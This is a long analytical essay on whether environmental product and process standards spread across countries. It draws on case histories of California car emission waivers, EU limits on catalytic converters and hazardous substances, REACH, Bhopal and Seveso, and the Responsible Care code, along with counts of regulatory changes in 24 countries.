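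The American case is weaker evidence, since oil companies had reason to oppose an energy tax whether or not any factory would move. The European condition is stronger evidence, because the Commission wrote the fear of competitors into the text. But energy taxes are an extreme case, with high costs for some industries and benefits that go mostly to foreigners, so we can infer little from them about ordinary rules on local smoke.

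Gareth Porter suspects that rapidly industrialising countries are "stuck at the bottom", a more pessimistic version of the same idea in which the rules stall before they have achieved much. The theory makes this plausible, because countries that export similar goods at similarly low prices have more to lose from a small difference in costs, so *e* in Holzinger's condition would be large. Porter's claim also concerns enforcement, which a government can relax without changing the law. That makes the claim difficult to test with written rules, and it remains a conjecture.

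### Predictions for different trade rules

Holzinger and Sommerer derived predictions from the theory and tested them on the environmental rules of 24 countries. The predictions apply only if rules cost enough to influence where firms invest, and if firms do not generally seek out clean places.

| | Product standards | Process standards | Standards that do not affect trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments may exclude goods for environmental reasons** | Race to the top or to the bottom | No race; different standards coexist | No race; different standards coexist |
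| **Mutual recognition** | Race to the bottom | Race to the bottom | No race; different standards coexist |

Under mutual recognition, theory predicts the same outcome for product and process standards, because a strict country must admit the cheaper goods in either case. The contrast between them therefore depends on governments' power to exclude goods. But that power cannot be the whole explanation, because in the first row governments have it for both kinds of standard and only product standards may race upward.

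Holzinger attributes the remaining difference to what companies gain from uniform rules. Car makers want a single exhaust limit, but different limits on factory smoke do not split the market for steel. If the strict country shuts out steel from dirty furnaces, the lax country's producers lose sales there but keep their cost advantage at home. In her model these effects cancel out, and each country keeps the standard it prefers.

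They cancel only because she assumes the two countries have equal shares of the market. A country that exports most of its steel to the strict market would lose far more than it gained at home, so it would have good reason to clean up its furnaces. The right to exclude goods because of how they were made should therefore at least protect strict process standards from cheaper imports, and might spread them to countries that depend heavily on the strict market.

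Holzinger doubted that governments could often use such a right, because they can rarely monitor foreign factories. She added that a trade barrier is not necessary. If enough customers in the strict country refused to buy steel from dirty furnaces, the lax country's producers would lose the same sales.

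## Case history: car emission standards

California has limited car exhaust since the 1960s. For most of that time, the state could bar cars that exceeded its limits from its market, the power Scharpf considered decisive. In 2025 Congress took part of that power away. The history therefore shows how strict limits spread while California could exclude cars, and provides early evidence of what happens when it cannot.

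### From Los Angeles smog to a federal limit

California's first rule on car pollution, issued in 1961, ordered carmakers to fit a device that sends fumes leaking from inside the engine back into the cylinders to burn. According to the California Air Resources Board (2026), the state's regulator, the requirement applied to new American-made cars from 1963. Carmakers installed the device nationwide from that model year, although no federal law required it. The device cut a typical car's emissions of hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel, which helps to form smog) by about 24 percent.

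Exhaust controls spread more slowly. For 1966 models with larger engines, California limited hydrocarbons to 275 parts per million of exhaust and carbon monoxide to 1.5 percent, according to Ate Up With Motor's *A Summary of Early U.S. Emissions Standards*. MJBA (2018), a consultancy, found that these were the world's first tailpipe limits. This time carmakers fitted the equipment only to cars for California, until federal limits took effect with the 1968 models. The likely reason is that putting exhaust controls on every car, unlike the simple crankcase device, was no cheaper than keeping two versions.

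According to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), Congress authorised federal limits in 1965 mainly because of testimony from James Quigley, a federal health official. He told senators that carmakers would go out of their minds if Delaware, Maryland and Pennsylvania each passed a different law. In *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026), Judge Beryl Howell quotes an earlier court's finding that the first federal limits were "largely borrowed from California".

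By 1967 several other states were preparing to set their own limits, as California had. Carmakers asked for a single national standard, and Congress barred states from setting limits for new cars. California's representatives won an exception for any state that had adopted exhaust limits before 30 March 1966, which only California had done. California could apply for a waiver, which is federal permission to enforce stricter limits. A Senate committee reasoned that carmakers could keep their costs down if they faced "only one potential variation". California received its first waiver in 1969, and its limits began to differ from the federal ones again with the 1970 models.

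Unlike the exporters in Vogel's account, carmakers in 1967 asked Congress to stop the states from setting limits, and in return they accepted a federal limit modelled on California's. They wanted one rule because building several versions of a car was costly. That does not explain why the rule was strict, which probably had more to do with voters' concern about smog and California's proof that carmakers could meet the limits.

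Congress also set strict emission standards on its own, so not every later tightening should be credited to California. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, the Clean Air Act of 1970 required 90 percent cuts in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by the 1975 model year, and in nitrogen oxides by 1976.

### The states that copied California

In 1977 Congress let other states adopt California's limits instead of the federal ones. Many states were struggling to meet federal clean-air deadlines and wanted cleaner cars to help. The two main conditions were that a state's limits be identical to California's and that carmakers get two years' notice. A House committee thought this would not burden the industry unduly, because carmakers had to build cars for California "in any event". In 1990 Congress also banned state rules that would force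 carmakers to build a "third vehicle", different from both the California car and the federal one.

By May 2025, 17 states and the District of Columbia had adopted at least some of California's limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025). Together with California, they accounted for 39.7 percent of new registrations of cars and other light vehicles. Each state that joins shrinks the market for dirtier cars, so carmakers have less reason to build a separate model for the remaining states.

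Even so, carmakers kept building two versions for many years. Legislators wrote the 1990 law on the assumption that there was a California car and a "49-state" car. California's market alone was evidently not enough to make carmakers sell the California version everywhere. The limits spread across the country mostly because legislators and regulators adopted them.

Emission standards also spread through bargaining. In 1990 California announced a programme that averaged emissions across each maker's sales. For ordinary cars, the limit on smog-forming organic gases fell from 0.250 grams per mile in 1994 to 0.062 in 2003. The programme also required 2 percent of each large maker's sales to be zero-emission cars by 1998, rising to 10 percent by 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars, and the batteries were not ready. In 1990 the regulator expected an electric car to cost about $1,350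 more than a petrol car by 2000, but in 2000 its staff put the difference at about $20,000.

California dropped the quota for 1998 to 2002. In return, the National Research Council reports, seven carmakers agreed in 1996 to sell low-emission cars nationwide several years before federal law could have required them. California thus obtained cleaner cars in states where it had no authority by relaxing a rule that carmakers could not meet.

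| Control | California | Rest of the country | How it spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crankcase device | In force 1963 | 1963 models | Carmakers' own choice |
| Limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide in exhaust | 1966 models | 1968 models | Federal limits |
| On-board computer that detects emission faults | Required by a 1988 rule | Required by a 1990 law | Act of Congress |
| Low-emission cars | From 1994 models | From 1999 models in the Northeast, 2001 elsewhere | Agreement with carmakers |
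| Quota for zero-emission cars | Planned for 1998, then postponed and diluted | No national quota | Some states copied it |

Federal limits continued to follow California's. In 2014 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted national limits that match the state's for 2025 models, at an average of 0.03 grams per mile for organic gases and nitrogen oxides combined.

### Europe's dispute over catalytic converters

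A catalytic converter is a chamber in the exhaust pipe, coated with precious metals, that turns most of the pollutants into less harmful gases. American cars had them from the mid-1970s, while European limits remained loose enough to meet without them. In 1983 West Germany, alarmed by dying forests, announced that it would impose American-style limits from 1986.

German makers of large cars could accept having to fit catalytic converters, since they already fitted them to the cars they sold in the United States. French and Italian companies sold mostly small cars at home, and a converter would raise the price of a small car by a larger percentage. Britain hoped that engines designed to burn less fuel would make converters unnecessary.

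Germany's legal position was weaker than California's, because a 1970 European Community directive forbade member states to refuse cars on pollution grounds if the cars met the common limits. Germany therefore used tax breaks to favour cleaner cars while it pressed for stricter common limits. It also needed its neighbours to sell unleaded petrol, because leaded petrol ruins a catalytic converter and German drivers had to refuel when they went on holiday in countries such as Italy.

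In 1985 most governments accepted a compromise with strict limits for large cars and lenient ones for small cars. Denmark blocked it as too weak. Scharpf describes this kind of veto as one reason common product standards in Europe end up high. Denmark's veto lasted only until the Single European Act introduced majority voting, and the other governments adopted the compromise in 1987.

Strict limits for small cars came next. The Netherlands offered tax breaks for small cars that met American-style limits, and in 1989 the European Parliament used its new powers to insist on similar limits in every member state. The governments gave way and cut the carbon monoxide limit for small cars from 45 grams per test to 19, which in practice required a catalytic converter. A 1991 directive extended strict limits to cars of every size, and by 1993 they applied to all new cars.

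The market partly explains why German carmakers did not fight their own government, since they had already learned how to comply by exporting to America. But French, Italian and British law changed because governments voted in Brussels under pressure from the European Parliament. This is the route through Community institutions that Golub described. Without those institutions, Germany would have had to either back down or close its market to millions of French and Italian cars. It is hard to say how far its standard would then have spread.

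### Canada's twelve-year delay

Canada was slow to match American emission limits, though it should have been an easy case for the California effect. A 1965 trade agreement had merged its car industry with the American one, and Canadian factories sent most of their output to the United States. Canada kept its limits unchanged from the 1975 to the 1987 model years while the United States tightened its own. From 1981, the American limit for carbon monoxide was 3.4 grams per mile, and the Canadian limit was 25. Canada did not catch up until the 1988 model year.

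Canadian factories evidently did not need a clean-car law at home to build clean cars for export. Carmakers could sell cheaper versions to Canadians, as they had once done with Americans outside California. Canada tightened its limits in the 1980s at least partly for political reasons. It was asking the United States to cut the pollution that causes acid rain, and its own lax car limits weakened its case.

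Since the 2004 model year, Canadian regulations have largely adopted the federal American limits by referring to them directly. A Canadian limit set this way tightens when the American one does, but it also loosens when the American one does unless Canada intervenes.

### When California's permission came under attack

Until recently California could count on getting its waivers. The EPA granted more than 100 from 1967 onward and refused only one outright, in 2008, for limits on greenhouse gases from cars. It reversed that refusal the following year.

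In September 2019 the EPA withdrew the parts of California's 2013 waiver that covered greenhouse gases and zero-emission cars. Honda, Ford, Volvo, BMW and Volkswagen still agreed with California to keep cutting emissions. They had already invested in cleaner models, and demand for electric cars was growing. This is the best evidence that a strict standard can keep its influence after a state loses the power to bar cars that don't meet it.

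General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler, by contrast, sided with the federal government in court. General Motors changed sides within weeks of the 2020 presidential election, which suggests that it expected California to regain its power to set its own standards. The EPA restored the waiver in 2022. The five companies may have expected this earlier, in which case they were preparing for California's rules to return rather than following rules they thought were gone for good.

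A more serious loss came in 2025, when Congress repealed three waivers under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that lets simple majorities repeal recent agency rules. The EPA had sent the waivers to Congress in February. Congress's audit office and the Senate's adviser on procedure both concluded that the waivers were not rules, but the Senate voted to repeal them, and President Trump signed the repeals on 12 June. The act also forbids an agency to reissue substantially the same rule without a new law, so a later president could not simply restore the waivers.

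One of the three covered California's newest car rule, which required electric cars to make up 35 percent of new sales in 2026 and 100 percent in 2035, according to Jones Day's *Active Battle Over the California Clean Air Act Waiver Continues* (2025). The other two covered trucks. California and ten other states sued on the day of the signing. As of late October 2026, the Climate Litigation Database's entry for *California v. United States* listed no decision on whether the repeals were legal.

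In June 2026 the EPA sent Congress four more waivers, including those for California's older greenhouse gas limits and clean-car programme. Two waivers for ships and harbour craft followed in July. California sued over the four sent in June, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Preliminary Injunction in Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration’s Attack* (2026) announced a temporary court order in the state's favour on 2 September. Judge Howell pointed out that each waiver stated that it was not a rule.

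On 4 November, senior Republican senators asked an appeals court to overturn her decision (Shepardson 2026, *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling*). By then the Senate had effectively run out of time to repeal these waivers through the fast procedure. California has therefore lost its newest car and truck rules for now but still holds the older waivers.

### How carmakers and states responded

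Carmakers did not side with California in 2025 as five of them had after 2019. Shepardson reports that Toyota, General Motors and others lobbied for relief from the state rules before Congress acted. Groups representing carmakers and dealers later asked to join the California lawsuit as defendants, and in July 2026 an appeals court ruled that three of the groups were entitled to join.

In July 2023 the main truck makers promised to meet California's standards whatever happened in court or in federal law, according to the National Law Review. In August 2025, two months after the repeals left California unable to enforce its rules, four of them sued to get out of the agreement.

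Most of the states that copied California's standards supported California in court, but some had already wavered on its newest car rule, which sets a sales quota for electric cars. According to the Sierra Club's *What Will Happen if Republicans Revoke California's Clean Air Act Waiver?*, nearly a dozen had planned to follow the rule. Maryland and Vermont relaxed or paused enforcement in the spring of 2025, before the repeals became law, so the loss of legal power cannot explain their decisions. A sales quota is harder to meet than an exhaust limit because a carmaker can redesign an engine but cannot make enough people buy electric cars.

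It is too early to measure how the repeals have affected the cars themselves. Carmakers plan models years ahead, so many of the cars they sold in 2026 reflect decisions made before the repeals. A federal tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars also ended in September 2025, and in December Ford announced $19.5 billion in charges as it cut back its electric plans. Those figures do not show how much the loss of California's rule contributed to the cutback.

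Fuel producers challenged the waiver that the EPA restored in 2022, arguing that California's rules reduced their sales. An appeals court held in 2024 that they could not sue, because nothing in the record showed that carmakers would change their plans for the model years at issue if the rules disappeared. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2025, finding that striking down the rules would probably restore at least some of the lost sales. The case decided only who may sue, but the producers would have had little reason to spend years fighting rules that carmakers were going to follow anyway.

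### Which mechanisms the history supports

Buyers' demand explains little of the spread of exhaust limits, because drivers gain little personally from them. It explains more about electric cars, which some people prefer for their own sake. The agreements after 2019 are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Carmakers kept to California's programme partly because it favoured electric cars, which they expected to sell, and they might not do the same for a limit that buyers never notice.

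The power to exclude noncompliant cars is a better-supported explanation. In states that copy California, dealers can sell only new cars certified to its limits, and carmakers met those limits for decades whether or not they liked them. When that power weakened, several large companies tried to escape the rules. Easy verification also helped, although Volkswagen's cheating showed that a company can fool the test.

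The cost of building separate models affected politics more than it affected what carmakers sold. It led carmakers to seek a national standard in 1967 and Congress to insist that states copy California exactly or not at all. It did less to make carmakers sell one clean car everywhere, as the "49-state" car and Canada's long delay show. The theory also tends to overlook the role of local harm. Other states had their own smog and federal deadlines to meet, which gave them reasons to copy California that were unrelated to trade.

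This evidence comes from one favourable case. Vogel named the effect after California because its car limits had spread, so we cannot use the case to judge how often strict product standards spread. California also had advantages that few governments share, including a huge car market and a special exemption in federal law. A fairer test would count how many of all the product rules California has adopted were also adopted by other governments. Small petrol engines, such as those in lawn mowers, would be a useful case to include. California may regulate them, but since 2004 Congress has forbidden other states to adopt new limits copied from California's. If federal limits on mowers followed California's as closely as federal limits on cars did, the states that copied California's car limits would matter less to the spread of those limits than they seem to.

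## Case history: chemical substances and chemical plants

Governments limit the hazardous substances in the goods people buy, and they also regulate safety and pollution at the plants that make those substances. Chemical companies therefore face both product and process standards. Comparing how the two spread keeps the industry constant, although their histories differ in other ways.

### Europe's limits on substances in electronics

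In late 2001 Dutch officials stopped about 1.3 million Sony PlayStation consoles from going on sale because their cables contained more cadmium, a toxic metal, than Dutch law allowed. Sony had to replace the parts and afterwards began checking its suppliers' materials much more closely.

The EU gave all its members a similar power with a 2003 directive restricting hazardous substances, known as RoHS. From July 2006 it barred most new electrical goods from sale if any material in them contained more than 0.1 percent by weight of lead, mercury, hexavalent chromium or either of two groups of flame retardants. The limit for cadmium was 0.01 percent. The EU later restricted four chemicals that soften plastic.

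Lead was the hardest to remove, because manufacturers used it in the solder that joins components to circuit boards. Lead-free solder melts at a higher temperature, so factories had to adjust their ovens and buy components that could stand the heat. A company that wanted to keep leaded versions for other markets needed separate stocks of parts and separate production lines. The extra cost of making each product lead-free was small by comparison, so many companies changed everything they made. Steve Jobs wrote in 2007 that all Apple's products worldwide met the European limits. The United States had no equivalent federal law at the time and still has none.

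The change even reached companies that the directive exempts. Makers of aircraft and military equipment often preferred leaded solder because they doubted that lead-free joints would last. After component makers switched, some of these companies had to pay to have lead-free parts recoated with leaded solder. No rule required them to use lead-free parts and they did not want them, so the only plausible explanation is that component makers wanted to avoid the cost of making two versions.

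Several governments then passed their own versions, usually with the same limits but a narrower scope.

| Place | Limits or labels from | What it copied | What it left out at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 2006 | The six substances and their limits | Any ban; it required labels on seven kinds of product |
| California | January 2007 | The limits on heavy metals | Flame retardants, and most goods without a video screen |
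| China | March 2007 | The six substances and their limits | Any ban; it required labels |
| South Korea | January 2008 | The six substances and their limits | All but ten kinds of product |
| India | May 2014 | The six substances and their limits | Tools and toys, among other goods |

California, which led on car exhausts, followed Europe here, and its law refers directly to the European one. China made the limits binding in 2019 for 12 kinds of product, and in 2025 issued a broader mandatory standard that takes effect in August 2027. This sequence fits Vogel's account quite well, since Chinese factories had already learned to meet the limits for export. But severe pollution from scrapped electronics also gave China its own reason to act.

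### REACH, a harder law to copy

The EU's general chemicals law, REACH, took effect in June 2007. Companies that make or import chemicals must determine each chemical's properties and enter them in a central database (Ranger, *EU REACH regulation*, 2026). They must do this for any chemical they make or import in amounts of one tonne or more a year, and they may not sell it until they have registered it. The EU can also restrict particular uses.

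South Korea introduced a registration law similar to REACH in 2015 and Turkey did so in 2017, while Britain kept a copy of REACH when it left the EU. Turkey and Britain then postponed their registration deadlines. China requires registration only for new substances, which leaves out the thousands already in use. The United States reformed its chemicals law in 2016 and told the EPA to review existing chemicals, but it did not require companies to supply a basic set of safety data to keep selling them.

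Trade with Europe only partly explains this. Turkey has a customs union with the EU and was a candidate for membership. South Korea acted after a disinfectant for household humidifiers killed many people. American chemical companies, which export heavily to Europe, lobbied against REACH with their government's help while the EU was drafting it.

In Vogel's account, exporters who comply with a rule abroad come to favour the same rule at home. Chemical exporters had little reason to do so because registration changes a company's paperwork, not the chemical. A company can register a solvent in Europe and sell the same solvent in Ohio without registering it there. It doesn't need a second production line, so a common rule would save it little.

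### Delay in Europe

In 2020 the European Commission promised to tighten REACH. In April 2026 it abandoned the plan, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The Commission's internal review board had rejected a draft in September 2025. The Commission also appears to have dropped a proposed duty to register polymers, the long molecules that make up plastics. The EU has also postponed revised rules on labelling chemicals from January 2028 to January 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU governments back new packaging laws to balance market ease and safety* (2026).

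So far this looks more like regulatory chill than loosening. REACH remains in force. By July 2026 the Commission had adopted 11 new restrictions since 2022, and six more were in the final stages, according to the EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026). In November it restricted lead in fishing weights. The limits on electronics also remain. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *Webinar* (2026) explains that from August 2027 companies will send exemption requests to the EU's chemicals agency instead of the Commission. The Commission will still decide on them.

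The Council of the EU's *REACH Regulation* (2026), a background paper for environment ministers, lists high energy costs and competition from foreign companies, some of which do not comply with EU rules, among the reasons for the retreat. In 2,603 checks across 29 countries, inspectors found that a third of the substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration and that 16 percent of the restricted substances they checked broke the rules. These were targeted checks, so the rates may not hold for all imports. They still show that authorities can have much more power to exclude goods in law than in practice, especially when foreign sellers post parcels directly to customers.

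If enough illegal goods get in, a product standard burdens mainly domestic firms, as a process standard does. Lobbying probably mattered too. A campaign group counted 93 meetings between members of the Commission and industry, compared with 14 with civil society, according to the Food Packaging Forum.

### Bhopal and its sister plant

On the night of 2 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a highly poisonous liquid used to make pesticides, escaped as gas from a plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Union Carbide, an American company that made the same chemical at Institute, West Virginia, owned just over half of the Indian company that ran the Bhopal plant.

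Water had entered a storage tank and set off a violent reaction. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while other investigators thought the water came from careless cleaning of the pipes. Either way, the equipment that should have limited the damage was not working. The plant's managers had shut down the tanks' refrigeration months earlier. A scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and the flare tower meant to burn it was out of service because workers had removed a section of pipe.

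Institute had computerised monitoring, while operators at Bhopal read gauges by hand and often noticed leaks when their eyes began to water. But Institute had safety problems too. The EPA counted 28 leaks of methyl isocyanate there between 1980 and 1984, and company surveyors warned in September 1984 that a runaway reaction could happen in the plant's tanks. In August 1985, after Union Carbide had spent about $5 million on improvements, a leak of another chemical sent about 135 people to hospital. The federal workplace safety agency later proposed a fine of $1.4 million for more than 200 alleged violations.

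The plants therefore differed largely in whether anyone made the managers keep safety equipment running. Union Carbide's procedures required refrigeration at Bhopal, as its investigators said in 1985. A team from the American parent had inspected the plant in 1982 and warned of possible toxic releases. India had factory safety laws, but the state around Bhopal reportedly had 15 inspectors for more than 8,000 factories.

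The Bhopal plant made pesticides for Indian farmers, and the Indian government wanted companies to manufacture in the country instead of importing. The plant sold less than it could produce and lost money, and managers cut staff and maintenance. This history casts doubt on the common account of Bhopal, in which a company moved dangerous work to a country with lax rules. Competition between governments for factories explains little of what happened. Strict rules in a foreign market could not have done much either, because the plant was not selling there.

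### The rules that followed Seveso

Europe had its own chemical disaster eight years earlier, in July 1976, when a runaway reaction at a plant near Seveso, north of Milan, released a cloud containing dioxin, a very poisonous by-product. Nobody died immediately, but the authorities evacuated more than 700 people, and almost 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. The Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche owned the plant through a subsidiary, so rich host countries also had trouble with foreign-owned plants.

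In 1982 the European Community's governments unanimously adopted a directive on major industrial accidents. Companies that held large quantities of listed chemicals had to identify what could go wrong, take precautions and report to the authorities, and people living nearby had to receive information. The governments tightened the directive in 1987 and 1988, after the Bhopal disaster and a warehouse fire near Basel that poisoned the Rhine. The current version has applied since 2015, and countries that join the EU must adopt it.

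A process standard thus spread across a continent, but it did so through legislation passed after disasters. No government could threaten to keep out chemicals from plants that lacked a safety report, and none can now. The directive's preamble did include a concern about trade, which was that different national rules might distort competition. One would expect this concern from governments in Scharpf's prisoner's dilemma.

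His other game implies that poorer members should have resisted a common rule, but they did not. This was probably because precautions and reports cost little compared with an accident, and because the 1982 directive left each government a good deal of freedom to decide which precautions were adequate.

Outside Europe, India issued rules in 1989 that also required safety reports from sites holding large quantities of listed chemicals. The United States wrote its own accident rules in the 1990s. Both countries had recently had chemical accidents of their own, India at Bhopal and the United States at Institute, West Virginia, so it is hard to say how much Europe's example influenced their rules.

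### The industry's voluntary code

The industry's own response to Bhopal was Responsible Care, a code of conduct that began in Canada. The main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, made it a condition of membership in 1989. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls also showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so each company had a reason to care how the others behaved.

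The code contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to keep reducing waste, for example, but could choose by how much. Each company assessed its own progress, its chief executive signed the report, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

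In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the code reduced pollution. They used the federal register of toxic releases, which Congress had created after Bhopal, to follow 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

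Members were dirtier than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they then improved more slowly. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by only about 2. However, when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms in their test of relative emissions, the gap was no longer statistically significant. With that control, the test depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it is not very informative. Their results give no sign that the code helped, but they are weaker evidence that it did harm.

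Firms chose whether to join, so if those with the hardest pollution problems joined, slow progress might reflect the problems and not the code. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger address this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by using the circumstances of a firm's other plants to predict whether it joins. For instance, if local pressure in New Jersey makes Dow Chemical more likely to join, Dow's plant in Louisiana becomes a member for reasons unrelated to its own pollution. The method assumes that what Dow learns in New Jersey does not also make its Louisiana plant cleaner.

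An early draft covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and showed no reduction in pollution per employee. In some versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee was 7 to 9 percent higher than that of comparable non-members. The version published in 2013 covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms and put members' toxicity-weighted pollution 15.9 percent higher, a difference equal to about four years of the industry's average progress. The estimate depends on the sample and the measure, but no version shows an average benefit.

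The same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a better result for safety. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, they studied 304 accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. They estimated that the code prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 member plants, a fall of 69 percent.

This figure should be treated with caution. Members' plants had more accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The estimate implies that without the code the members' rate would have been 4.31, almost four times the non-members' rate. It was also significant only at the 10 percent level, and when the researchers matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

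If the code did improve safety but not pollution, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a sensible explanation. An accident costs the company a great deal in liability and insurance, and closer attention from managers can help prevent one. Cutting toxic releases usually requires new equipment, and the company gained little from doing so because the law did not limit many of those releases. On this view, a voluntary code works best where the firm bears part of the harm.

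The programme made third-party certification compulsory from 2005, but this did not noticeably change the results. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found none on accidents at 1,136 facilities. Certifiers mainly checked that a company had a management system, and a company can have a good system on paper while setting modest goals.

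In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports some more favourable later research, in which members had become more likely to run management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. He also found that the programme had raised chemical companies' share prices by calming public fears. This helps explain why companies supported the code, but it does not show that plants became safer.

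### How the code went abroad

Responsible Care reached about 60 countries without any law requiring it. Vogel and Kagan cite Ronie Garcia-Johnson's *Exporting Environmentalism* (2000), which documents how American multinationals promoted the code among foreign and local chemical firms in Mexico and Brazil. This is an exception to the expectation that process standards stay local. The companies had a motive that the theory of factory rules tends to leave out. After Bhopal, an accident at any company's plant could damage the whole industry's reputation, even in distant countries.

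But companies that share a reputation benefit from looking safe as well as from being safe. The American studies give little reason to assume that plants in Mexico or Brazil became cleaner because their owners signed the code, and companies there faced weaker regulators. A Tufts University study summarised by Vogel and Kagan found that many American companies' plants in developing countries protected the environment less than their plants at home. The study attributed this partly to poor local infrastructure and less experienced workers. Other researchers found some plants abroad with more innovative environmental measures than their American counterparts, so multinational ownership alone does not determine how well a plant protects the environment.

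### Separating the type of rule from everything else

The electronics limits spread faster and more completely than European rules on plant safety, but the difference could have several causes. Disasters drove much of the legislation on plants, and one also led to South Korea's registration law for chemicals. India in 1984 was far poorer than West Virginia and had fewer inspectors, which would have made Bhopal more dangerous regardless of who owned it. Bhopal and Institute are also just one pair of plants, and people compare them only because one failed catastrophically.

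Hexavalent chromium allows a more direct comparison, because Europe regulates it both in products and in production processes. It can cause lung cancer in workers who inhale it. RoHS limits how much may remain in a finished electrical product. Foreign manufacturers must meet that limit to sell in Europe, and many changed the coatings on their screws and metal casings to do so.

REACH covers the use of hexavalent chromium in European factories. Since 2017, companies there have needed permission to use its most common industrial form for chrome plating. A finished chrome-plated tap contains ordinary metallic chromium, which is harmless to the user, and no detectable hexavalent chromium. Importers of such taps need no permission, regardless of how the taps were plated, so foreign platers can continue as before. European platers complain that this puts them at a disadvantage.

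Neither a disaster nor the wealth of the country making the rule can explain this contrast. But the contrast does not show which feature of the tap matters most, because four occur together: buyers have no reason to care about the plating bath, the harm stays with foreign workers, inspectors cannot easily detect the method, and the tap can be legally imported.

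## Statistical studies: how written rules and their enforcement changed

Researchers tend to write case histories about standards that spread or plants that failed. Counting every change to a fixed list of standards avoids this bias. To test the theory's predictions for product and process standards, Holzinger and Sommerer recorded each change to 17 environmental standards in 24 countries between 1970 and 2005. The sample covers nearly all of western Europe, five eastern European countries, the United States, Japan and Mexico.

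The study uses standards that contain a number, because it is easy to tell whether a number has become stricter. Six are product standards: limits on sulphur in gas oil, lead in petrol, three pollutants in car exhaust, and noise from lorries. Eight are process standards. Three of these limit what large combustion plants, such as power stations, emit into the air, and five limit the lead, copper, zinc, chromium and organic waste that factories discharge into rivers and lakes. The last three standards, on motorway noise and on recycling glass and paper, have little to do with trade and are useful for comparison.

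### Counting the changes

Governments changed these standards 918 times, and 865 of those changes (94 percent) made them stricter. These totals are sums of the figures Holzinger and Sommerer give for each standard, since they don't give figures for each kind of standard.

| Kind of standard | Number of standards | All changes | Stricter | Laxer | Changes per standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 6 | 569 | 550 | 19 | 95 |
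| Process | 8 | 253 | 229 | 24 | 32 |
| Little effect on trade | 3 | 96 | 86 | 10 | 32 |

The United States and Japan loosened none of the 17 standards in 35 years, and most western European countries loosened one or two, which is strong evidence against a general race to the bottom in written law. Germany loosened more because it relaxed some ambitious recycling targets.

Product standards were loosened even less often than the table suggests, in only three of more than 550 changes. Of the 19 changes recorded as loosening them, 16 concerned nitrogen oxides from cars and did not allow more pollution. The European Union had changed its car emissions test, and five countries had switched from the American test to the European one. The new tests gave higher readings for the same car, so governments raised the legal limits to match.

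Process standards also rose, contrary to the simplest version of the theory. But governments changed them only a third as often, on average, as product standards, and no more often than standards that hardly affect trade. Part of this gap arises because three of the six product standards limit pollutants in car exhaust, and governments usually change all three at once. Without those three, the average for product standards falls from 95 changes to 75, which is still more than twice the figure for process standards.

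Almost all the loosening of process standards involved limits on factory discharges, which governments loosened in 23 of 133 changes, compared with 1 of 120 for combustion plants. Holzinger and Sommerer trace these cases largely to Mexico and eastern Europe. Most eastern European governments had adopted extremely strict limits for the sake of their reputation but had not applied them. In the 1990s they replaced these with limits they considered realistic, so factories there may have faced stricter demands in practice even though the written limits were looser.

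This explanation is convincing for eastern Europe, where whole legal systems changed after 1989. It is less complete for Mexico, which joined the North American Free Trade Agreement in the same decade. Holzinger and Sommerer don't present evidence about the Mexican government's motives, so competition for factories could have played some part, but there are too few cases to tell.

### First limits and later ones

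The count treats a country's first limit as a step up, however lenient the limit is. That is reasonable, since a lenient limit is stricter than none, but it groups governments that have just begun to regulate a problem, such as copper discharges, with governments that are demanding more of factories that already comply with a limit.

A later article by Holzinger and Sommerer, *Was verursacht die Aufwärtsspirale in der Umweltpolitik?* ("What causes the upward spiral in environmental policy?", 2012), reports how many countries had each limit at various dates. These counts can be used to separate the upward changes into first limits and tightenings of existing limits. The increase in the counts between 1970 and 2005 is roughly the number of first limits, provided that few countries repealed a limit and later brought it back. The remaining upward changes must be tightenings.

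| Kind of standard | First limits | Existing limits tightened | Existing limits loosened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | about 126 | about 424 | 19, of which 16 came from the new car tests |
| Combustion plants | about 64 | about 55 | 1 |
| Factory discharges | about 70 | about 40 | 23 |

Product and process standards differ much more here than in the headline figures. On average, countries with a product limit tightened it about three times, those with a limit for combustion plants tightened it about once, and those with discharge limits tightened only about half of them at all. When governments revised an existing discharge limit, they loosened it in more than a third of cases.

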